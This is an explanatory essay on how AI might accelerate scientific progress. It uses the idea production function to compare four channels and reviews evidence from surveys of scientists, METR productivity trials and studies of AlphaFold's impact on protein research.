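# How AI could speed up science: better tools, more researchers, bigger budgets and automated research

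## What sets the pace of science, and where could AI change it?

Economists treat scientific and technological progress as a production process that turns researchers, equipment and money into new ideas. Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the output of this process in four ways: by giving scientists tools that help them get more done, by taking over other jobs so that more people can become scientists, by enlarging the economy that pays for research, and by carrying out research itself. These channels differ greatly in how much they could raise output, and comparing them requires a common unit.

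Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US economic growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Part of this growth comes from more machines and more schooling. Economists credit the rest to better technology, which they measure as total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined labour and capital. The question is then what makes technology improve, and how quickly.

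### An equation for ideas

The usual answer is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, known as the idea production function:

g = α S^λ A^(-β)

Here g is the annual percentage growth in the level of technology, A. S is the amount of research done by people or machines, measured in equivalent human researchers. The constant α only sets the units. Progress is faster when more research is being done and slower when technology is already advanced. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) determine how strong these effects are.

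λ captures the duplication effect. When twice as many people work on science at the same time, some of them chase the same result, so progress less than doubles. A λ of 1 would mean no such loss. A common assumption is 0.75, under which doubling S makes progress 2^0.75 = 1.68 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it only about thirty times as fast.

β captures the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Researchers pick the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work. The estimate used here for the whole economy is 2.4, which is steeper than it may look. Once technology has doubled, keeping up the old growth rate takes about nine times as much research effort as before (2 to the power 2.4/0.75).

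Now suppose that technology grows at a constant rate for a long time, as it roughly has. If g is constant, the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too, so S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of S, the second at β times g. Setting the two equal gives the steady state:

g = λ × (growth of S) / β

With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing 4% a year, g is 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the same values. The formula includes the growth of the research workforce but not its size, so a world that kept the same number of equally productive scientists for ever would go on making discoveries, but its percentage growth would sink towards zero.

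### The evidence, and the dispute over it

The numbers are based mainly on *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the growth of research effort with the growth of its results. The paper divides research spending by researchers' wages to get an "effective" number of researchers. In the US economy, that number has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while the rate of technological progress has stayed roughly constant.

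They found the same pattern in narrower fields. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years for half a century, but by 2014 sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yields of major US crops grew a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. According to the blog Nintil, the economists Böing and Hünermund later applied the method to firms in Germany and China and found that research productivity was falling there too.

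This evidence determines the ratio of λ to β much better than it determines either number alone. If λ is 1, the Bloom data give a β of 3.1; if λ is 0.75, they give 2.4. The ratio is close to a third in both cases, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use 0.32 in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that both exponents might be very high or very low. In the extreme case, both are zero. Some rival theories of growth come close to this. In these theories, extra researchers raise the growth rate only up to a ceiling, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence, so an enormous AI workforce would achieve rather little.

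That case is hard to rule out with data. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to fit the equation to US productivity, computer chess and other software, and report that often no measure of research input fits significantly better than assuming λ = 0. This may reflect poor measures of input more than a true lack of effect. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the equation fits the longer historical record well, because it accounts for the acceleration of growth in the centuries when better technology allowed larger populations, and for the end of that acceleration once population growth slowed. This makes the equation a reasonable working model, but not an established law.

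Critics of Bloom and colleagues dispute the study's choice of units. The study defines a constant flow of ideas as one that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and Alston and Pardey (2022) argue in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that the finding depends on this definition. The OECD also considers this issue central to the debate. If a fixed team adds one bushel per acre to crop yields every year, its percentage contribution shrinks as yields rise, but it would be odd to call the team less productive.

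In the equation, a β of exactly 1 means that a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to technology each year. For computer chips, β is far below 1, since the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as chip density. A fixed team of chip researchers would therefore have added more transistors each year than the year before, so the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find looks quite different in absolute terms. For the whole economy, β is well above 1 at either value of λ, so the gains from a fixed workforce shrink even in absolute terms.

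*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents a more damaging challenge. Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them directly. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, illustrates the problem using the example of seeds. If plant breeders produce ever better varieties but farmers do not buy them, yields stagnate and the breeders look unproductive.

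Fort and colleagues therefore linked US patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021 and looked separately at the step from research to patents and the step from patents to growth. Patents per research dollar rose, and so did "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% near the end. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held steady, but everything else that contributes to firms' growth weakened.

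Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a compatible result using a different approach in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They find that the return on an extra dollar of research roughly doubled in US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. They infer that innovations also become obsolete faster, as competitors overtake them. If so, much of what a firm gains from its research is a loss to its rivals, and the economy gains less than firms' own returns suggest.

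Neither study settles the matter. Fort and colleagues concede that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may be both more important and increasingly hard to find. Still, their work suggests that the 2.4 may combine the difficulty of discovering things with the difficulty of getting discoveries into use. On either reading, the figure holds up as a summary of how measured productivity has responded to research effort since the 1930s, but it is a less reliable forecast of what a sudden surge in research by AI would do. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that on the Bloom reading, a large number of AI researchers is exactly what the economy lacks, while on the other reading the obstacle may lie elsewhere.

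### What counts as progress

Much of this argument comes down to measurement, and each of the usual yardsticks has its own fault.

Papers are easy to count, but a count treats a trivial paper and a great one alike. Weighting them by citations is an imperfect fix. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, argue that judging scientists by citations has pushed them towards safe, incremental work. Researchers have also built a score for "disruptive" papers, meaning those that later authors cite without citing the work that came before. The average score has fallen over the decades. But *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes an objection from Alexander Petersen and colleagues that the average should fall simply because there are more papers to cite. Their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

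Patents at least require novelty and some expectation of profit. But what a patent means changes with the law, and the trend depends on whose patents one counts. Fort and colleagues find that patent grants per unit of research input fell among publicly traded companies but rose across all firms.

Total factor productivity covers the whole economy, but nobody observes it directly. Statisticians calculate it as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital, so it includes any errors in the other figures. These errors can be large. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compare two estimates of China's annual productivity growth in the decades after 1978. One is 3.6% and the other is close to zero, largely because they use different series for the country's output.

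Another way to measure scientific progress is to list named discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse do this for the century from 1925 to 2025, with entries ranging from penicillin and the structure of DNA to the transistor and the internet. Such a list conveys what a hundred years of progress amounts to far better than a percentage does. But its entries are chosen with hindsight, and it has no unit for comparing the value of one discovery, such as the transistor, with that of another, such as penicillin.

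Research effort is about as hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they could not combine the research behind them into one series. Productivity is still the most useful measure for comparing the four channels, simply because the estimates of β for the whole economy refer to it.

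### Level gains and growth gains

If research effort doubled overnight and then kept growing at 4% a year, growth in technology would jump at once from 1.25% to 2.1% a year. It would then drift back down, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho derive an exact solution to the equation, which gives the following path with the values above.

| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with the old path | Lead over the old path |
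|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10% | the same | none |
| 10 | 1.79% | 7% higher | 5 years |
| 25 | 1.55% | 14% higher | 10 years |
| 50 | 1.37% | 19% higher | 14 years |
| 100 | 1.28% | 23% higher | 17 years |
| Long run | 1.25% | 24% higher | 17 years |

In the long run, the overnight doubling makes technology 2^(λ/β) = 1.24 times as high as it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to about 17 years of progress at the old pace. Research effort that grows 4% a year doubles in about 17 years anyway, so the overnight doubling just brings the larger workforce forward by that long. Technology stays permanently higher, but its growth rate returns to where it was. It takes about twenty years for half of the benefit to arrive.

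A growth gain is a lasting rise in the growth rate. With the exponents fixed, it requires research effort to keep growing at a higher rate than before. If S grew 8% a year instead of 4%, technology would eventually grow 2.5% a year, and would keep doing so for as long as the 8% lasted. In practice, a long run of level gains can look just like a growth gain until it stops.

The size of the level gain depends heavily on the ratio of λ to β. The economists Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that average ability among researchers fell as a larger share of the population entered research, so head counts exaggerate the growth in real effort. Trammell and Korinek report that, after correcting for this, Ekerdt and Wu put the ratio at about 3/5. Doubling effective research effort would then raise technology by 52% in the long run, equal to about 33 years of progress at the old pace. This is nearly twice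 the standard answer, and the difference comes entirely from the correction for researcher ability.

### Where the four channels enter

Better tools raise S without adding people. If AI assistants made every researcher 20% more productive, S would rise by 20%, and technology would end up about 6% higher, or about four and a half years ahead. This is a level gain, but it could become closer to a growth gain if the tools kept improving by a similar amount every few years. The trend in measured productivity gains is therefore at least as interesting as the latest figure.

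Freed labour raises S by adding researchers. Only about ten million of the world's eight billion people are researchers, so their number could grow a lot. Ten times as many researchers of the same quality would roughly double the technology level in the long run. But the share of people in research can rise only so far, so this too is a level gain, however large. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the newcomers would also be less able on average than existing researchers.

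Larger budgets can pay for more researchers and better equipment. If an economy spends a constant share of its income on research, S rises as the economy grows. But when many employers compete for the same scientists, part of the extra spending goes into higher wages, so doubling the budget does not double the research. The result is a level gain if AI enlarges the economy once, and a growth gain if AI makes it grow faster permanently.

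Automation differs because it makes S less dependent on the number of people, so research effort could grow as fast as computing power and software allow. Trammell and Korinek roughly calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, while research effort growing at 4% a year takes about 17 years to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on growth of this kind when they argue that a century of progress could fit into a decade. Their argument assumes that research is limited mainly by a shortage of thinking, but the tasks that AI does not speed up could hold back the whole process well before progress reaches that pace.

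Automation might also change the exponents, which the calculations so far have held fixed. Developers can run as many copies of their most capable model as their chips allow, so average ability need not fall as the workforce expands. Trammell and Korinek add that a bigger budget could buy larger AI systems as well as more of them, and one large, well-integrated system may waste less effort than thousands of separate minds that communicate slowly. Both effects would raise λ. β could also fall if ideas have been getting harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only a few existing ideas together. These are conjectures about systems that nobody has yet observed at scale, and estimates of λ from human laboratories are weak evidence about them.

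## How much time do AI assistants save scientists today?

Most scientists who use AI use a language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which is a general model that works with text and code. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. If these tools save time and scientists spend it on more research, research effort (S) rises. The size of the saving is uncertain because most of the evidence is scientists' own estimates, and in the one well-known experiment that compared such estimates with measured time, the estimates were far too high.

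### What scientists use the models for

A language model can summarise twenty papers and list where they disagree, write a script to clean an instrument's data, suggest why a statistical test gives an odd result, or turn rough notes into a draft. Agents can take on longer jobs because they are language models that use tools to plan and carry out a series of steps with little human direction. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes researchers giving agents literature searches, database queries, data curation and grant proposals, and getting results in minutes instead of hours or days. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted there, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight, but says agents "aren't fully reliable yet".

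Two studies from autumn 2026 use AI companies' records to show how common each use is. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It combines a sample of 15 million interactions with Gemini, a survey of more than 600 scientists, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Each specialised model makes one kind of scientific prediction; AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures. To identify scientific use in the Gemini data, the team removed private and educational use, kept the occupations in which research is concentrated, and then used a classifier to separate scientific work in those occupations from other work.

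Scientists account for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, and nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day. They use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predicting, generating and classifying data. They use the two kinds together, mostly for different tasks. Surveyed scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so a study of chatbots alone leaves out much of their AI use.

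The other study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), covers 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in an OpenAI plan for researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the scientists sent 580,186 scientific messages between 20 August and 22 September. Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 26.9%. Requests for ChatGPT to do a whole piece of research on its own made up 0.4%. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is a similar analysis of 207,000 research sessions.

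Scientists also use the models before the work starts. *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The scientists usually supplied the initial idea or question themselves. According to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, 36% of the messages about ideas asked ChatGPT to refine an idea the scientist already had, 35% gave it a specific question to help with, and 23% asked it to propose the question.

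A newer use of AI assistants is checking papers for errors. In 2026, two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, let authors run their manuscripts through a Google tool that does this. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and that 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Fixing those gaps took time but presumably improved the papers, so hours saved are an imperfect measure of an assistant's value.

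### From a faster task to a faster project

If a task takes up a share f of a project's time and AI makes that task s times as fast, the project's total time falls by f × (1 − 1/s). Halving the time for a task that takes up 20% of the project saves 10%, so the project goes 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast. Even if AI did the task instantly, the saving could not exceed 20%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it explains why a large speedup on a single task saves a much smaller share of a working week. A biologist who used to spend a fifth of the week coding and now codes 2.8 times as fast saves 13% of the week.

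The formula assumes that people do the same amount of each task as before, but they often do more of whatever has become easier. Liu and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, ran a randomised experiment with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students on a university machine learning course. With AI help, the teaching assistants gave more frequent and longer feedback without a loss of quality. Their total time on feedback rose slightly, so a survey about hours saved would miss the gain in feedback.

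Later steps in a project can also limit how much time AI saves overall. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study of software developers by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and finished releases by 30%. More new apps reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The researchers attribute this to the steps that people still do by hand, most of which come after the code is written. Such a step is a bottleneck, a necessary task that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. Research has many bottlenecks too. For example, if an experiment needs three weeks for cells to grow, writing the protocol faster does not shorten that wait.

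### What scientists say they save

Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues report that AI saves them just under 7 hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into more research. They also report more insights from other fields, but describe a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying AI output, and a shift towards safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues interpret this to mean that AI speeds up quantitative and computational work, and the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation.

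OpenAI's survey produced a much larger estimate. Its 251 participants estimated that the same amount of work, done equally well, would have taken them 1.9 times as long without AI. This is an average over eight kinds of research activity. Participants put the ratio at 2.83 for writing research software but only 1.35 for research administration, 智东西 reports.

The two surveys can be reconciled if the 1.9-fold speedup applies only to the work in which scientists use AI. In a 45-hour week, a scientist who saves 7 hours, as Google's respondents report, and fills them with more work gets through 52 hours' worth, or 1.16 times as much as before. Working 1.9 times as fast all week would gain about 40 hours, nearly six times as much as those respondents report. But if the speedup applies only to tasks that would take 15 hours without AI, those tasks take about 8 hours, saving 7. Both surveys would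 then imply that AI roughly halves the time needed for about a third of a scientist's former week.

Both figures are probably too high because of who supplied them. OpenAI's participants had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI, so they are likely to be keener on AI than most scientists. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese site ScienceNet, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people are poor judges of their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. Most of the people who ran these studies also work for the companies that sell the models.

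Checking and correcting AI output takes up some of the time saved. In the message data, Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. In the survey, 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, making it the most common one. Scientists have reason to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI, and none met the institute's standard for its own employees.

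In the most quoted result of the OpenAI survey, 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how much sooner it would come with AI. EconoTimes reports that 72% expected a gain of at least three years and 21.6% a gain of seven to ten. In mathematics and statistics, 31% expected the discovery to take under three years, compared with only 10% in engineering. These are forecasts by people who like the product, and the difference between fields is more informative than the 98%, since engineers have to build and test things, which mathematicians mostly don't.

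In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students. METR (2026) distinguishes a gain in speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from a gain in value (how much more useful work a person now delivers). For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data dashboard in an afternoon. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but without AI the researcher might never have built it. The median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on how the question was worded.

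Value is what matters for S, and even these answers may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents said AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more of the questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the change. METR's own staff, who know the research on how people misjudge such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

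### What happens when someone holds a stopwatch

METR's scepticism comes from an experiment it ran between February and June 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers thought it had saved them around a fifth of their time, overestimating the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

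The slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of assistants today, because it was measured with much weaker models and among people who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. The gap between people's believed and measured speed is harder to dismiss, because METR knows of no other study that has compared belief and measurement for the same people and the same quantity.

METR began another trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they do not trust the results. The ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits in 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero.

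The larger problem was that the experiment lost the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without it, especially for $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. METR (2026) therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was unclear how long those tasks had taken. The trial gives a rough idea of the direction of change since early 2025 but is weak evidence of its size.

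One way around this is to give everybody the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

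This is the trial closest to actual research, and the result is large. But every participant had an AI model, so the 1.8 compares a later model with an earlier one and doesn't show how either compares with working without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well because, unlike most scientific problems, its goal is a single number that a computer can check within the working day.

There is little evidence from outside computing. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), clinical research coordinators extracted key details from medical trial protocols with and without AI. With AI, they worked substantially faster and their accuracy scores rose by about half a standard deviation. However, this tedious task is a small part of running a clinical trial.

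The numbers from one famous study are not evidence, even where older articles repeat them. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about a company laboratory that had supposedly given an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists in random order. The paper reported 44% more new materials and 39% more patent applications. Policy writers soon cited it, and *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) links to it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

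### From hours to research effort

The best available figure for ordinary scientists is still the 7 hours a week they report saving. To convert this into a rise in S, we have to assume that they really save those hours, spend all of them on research, and get as much done in an extra hour as in an average one. If they also work a 45-hour week devoted entirely to research, S rises by 7/45, or 16%.

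The percentage gain depends a good deal on how many hours scientists spend on research, since many also teach and sit on committees. If only 30 of the 45 hours go to research, 7 more hours is a rise of 23%. But respondents put most, but not all, of the saved time back into research. If they reinvest three quarters and research fills the whole week, the rise is 12%. The 16% estimate is a reasonable middle value.

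The table applies the usual exponents (λ = 0.75, β = 2.4) to this figure and to three alternatives. The lowest alternative assumes that only the 58% of scientists who used AI tools in 2025 benefit. Of the two higher ones, one uses the bottom of METR's range for value and the other applies OpenAI's 1.9 to the whole week. In each case, research effort jumps once, and the baseline is the same as before, with technology growing 1.25% a year.

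| Assumed gain | Rise in research effort | Growth of technology just after the jump | Technology in the long run | Lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours a week for 58% of scientists | 9% | 1.33% | 3% higher | 2 years |
| 7 hours a week for all scientists | 16% | 1.39% | 5% higher | 4 years |
| 1.4 times as much valuable work | 40% | 1.61% | 11% higher | 8 years |
| 1.9 times as much work | 90% | 2.02% | 22% higher | 16 years |

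All four raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, and the size of each gain depends on the ratio of λ to β. With the higher ratio that Ekerdt and Wu propose, a 16% rise in research effort would raise technology by 9% in the long run instead of 5%.

The last row is hard to believe because its figure comes from enthusiasts and probably describes only AI-assisted tasks, yet it is applied to everything a scientist does. The second row is more credible but still shaky. It implies a saving of 13% (7 hours out of 52), but the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own time savings by about 40 percentage points, so surveys alone can't rule out a true figure near zero. Zero is unlikely, though, because the models have improved so much since then and METR's later trials point towards a saving.

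The first assumption to fail may be that an extra hour is worth as much as an average one. Scientists who already have a backlog of untested hypotheses gain little from spending another hour producing more. Asked to name up to three things that limit their research, 51.8% of OpenAI's respondents chose a shortage of time or staff, which an assistant can ease, but 43.8% chose funding and 25.5% chose the difficulty of validating or reproducing results.

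If the tools keep getting better, the benefit will also keep growing rather than arrive in a single jump. The median respondent to METR's survey said that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and would make it 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Going from 1.3 to 2 would mean a 54% rise in effective research effort within a year, at least for these workers, when 4% is normal. A few more years like that would look much more like faster growth than a one-time gain. But the March 2025 figure is from memory, and that month falls in the middle of a trial in which METR timed experienced developers and found that AI slowed them down. The two results could both be right, since the people and tasks were different, but the starting point of the trend is as uncertain as the rest of it.

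## Do specialised models such as AlphaFold lead to more discoveries?

Specialised models can reduce the number of experiments scientists need to run, whereas language models mostly save them time at a desk. A chemist looking for a drug has more molecules to choose from than anyone will ever make, and nearly all of them would fail. If a model can predict which ones are likely to work, the chemist can test those first. The number of extra discoveries depends on how much of the work was testing and on what has to happen after a test succeeds. Most of the evidence comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins.

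### Ranking candidates before testing them

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) treats research as a search through a huge set of possible designs. If a molecule can contain or lack each of N building blocks, there are 2^N combinations, or about a billion for 30 blocks. The researcher uses a theory, a hunch or an AI model to estimate each design's probability of success, then tests the designs one at a time, starting with the most promising. The search ends when a test succeeds, or when the next design's probability of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of testing it.

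Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 works. Finding one by testing at random takes 1,000 tests on average. If a model supplies a shortlist on which 1 in 20 works, it takes 20. At $2,000 a test, the average cost of a success drops from $2 million to $40,000. If a success is worth $1 million, random testing isn't worth starting, so the model makes possible a search that nobody would otherwise attempt.

Real shortlists are finite, so a researcher can test every candidate and find nothing. With 40 candidates that each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, against 4% for 40 random picks. But better predictions can also lower the chance of finding anything, because a more accurate model may show that many candidates once worth testing are hopeless, and the researcher then gives up sooner. Expected profit still rises in that case.

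If testing used to take half of a project's time, needing a fiftieth of the tests makes the project only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/50) = 1.96 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's 2026 chapter, *AI in Science*, instead multiplies the productivity of four stages: finding a question, having an idea, generating designs and testing them. A fiftyfold gain in one stage then raises output fiftyfold. That could be right for a field with plenty of good questions and idle laboratories, but the twofold figure is closer where the same people do all four jobs in turn. The 2023 paper itself warns that the gains may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity.

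The chapter also credits DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, with three conditions that a problem must meet to suit this approach. It must have too many possibilities to search exhaustively, a clear measure of success to train the model on, and enough data, real or simulated. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all three conditions.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its shape largely determines what it can do. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA. But finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Researchers have determined around 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, while databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences.

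AlphaFold2, which DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. When two amino acids tend to mutate together, they probably sit close together in the folded protein, and many such clues narrow down the shape. DeepMind trained the model on about 170,000 experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In a contest held every two years, judges score predictions against structures nobody has yet published. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold2 nearly 90, roughly the level the judges considered as good as an experiment. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

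Each prediction is a single static shape, with a confidence score for each part. It doesn't show what the protein does in a cell, or whether a drug that blocks it would help a patient. Many proteins also change shape as they work or when another molecule binds to them, and ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) notes that the model tends to reduce these shapes to a single dominant one. AlphaFold3, from 2024, models proteins together with drugs and other molecules, but John Moult, who founded the contest, told Scientific American that such problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet". The predictions are good, but Berkeley Lab reports that even the most confident ones have errors about twice as large as those in experimental structures.

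### Did experiments become unnecessary?

If AlphaFold's predictions could replace experiments, structural biologists should have started doing fewer experiments. Hill and Stein looked at 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, and found no decline in deposits. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals also went on publishing the structures at the same rate, which suggests that other biologists still wanted them, and that structural biologists weren't continuing only because they prefer the work they trained for.

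AlphaFold did change how researchers determine protein structures. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from a similar structure that is already known. When there isn't one, they can now start from a predicted structure instead. By early 2024, more than half of the new X-ray structures that named a starting model had used one from AlphaFold.

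Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found a larger but less welcome effect. They measured how much of each of 530,495 proteins AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. They compared how experimental work on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins changed after AlphaFold2's release. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, structure deposits rose by 41%, and further deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that were newly solved tended to be close relatives of those already solved. Researchers produced more structures that show a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule, but fewer from unexplored protein families.

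Well-predicted proteins differ from the rest in other ways that might have attracted research anyway. For example, they have more known relatives. Mohnen and Gans partly account for this by letting proteins with different histories follow different trends after 2021.

The studies also disagree about which proteins laboratories turned to. A 41% rise for well-predicted proteins could be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total if laboratories had moved away from poorly predicted ones. But that should have raised the average confidence score of newly solved proteins, and Hill and Stein found that it fell by about a point. They also report that Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) finds the opposite shift within narrow classes of protein, where structural biologists moved away from the ones AlphaFold predicts best. All three results might be correct, since raw averages and comparisons within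 a class can show different trends, but nobody has yet shown how to reconcile them.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) reports a more positive result on exploration. Its commissioned study, *Impacts of AI in Science*, covers 5 million publications, patents and protein structures, and links the use of AlphaFold2 to more novel structures. This correlation may exist because adventurous laboratories adopted the tool first. Mohnen and Gans's comparison across proteins is better evidence of the tool's effect.

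### Did biologists discover more?

Most people who use protein structures don't work them out themselves. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for instance, studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory had found an essential protein on the egg but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led her team to propose that the egg protein recognises three sperm proteins joined together, and their experiments supported this.

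To find out how common such cases are, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in July 2021 with those that did not (the "unsolved" proteins). AlphaFold supplied structures for the unsolved proteins but added little for the others. The sample covers 546,646 proteins, 92% of them unsolved. Hill and Stein counted the papers about each protein that expert curators judged important, leaving out those that only report structures. Research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to solved ones, and the increase reached 35% to 40% by 2024. The ranges reflect different ways of counting papers that cover several proteins.

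The estimates are relative, so the table converts them into changes for each group, comparing 2022–2024 with 2017–2021. A paper on several proteins counts as a fraction of a paper for each protein.

| | Proteins with an earlier structure | Proteins without one | Relative gain (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | down 39% | down 26% | 22% (19% to 26%) |
| Published tests of drug-like molecules | down 44% | down 43% | 2% (−22% to 34%) |

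Paper counts fall for both solved and unsolved proteins, probably because curators take time to add recent work. Comparing the two groups cancels out that delay, but it doesn't separate new research from research that biologists moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones. Before AlphaFold, unsolved proteins accounted for about 44% of the papers. If none of their gain was research moved from solved proteins, the total number of papers rose by about 10%. If all of it was, the total did not rise, and AlphaFold only changed which proteins biologists study. That may still be valuable, since they had neglected most proteins.

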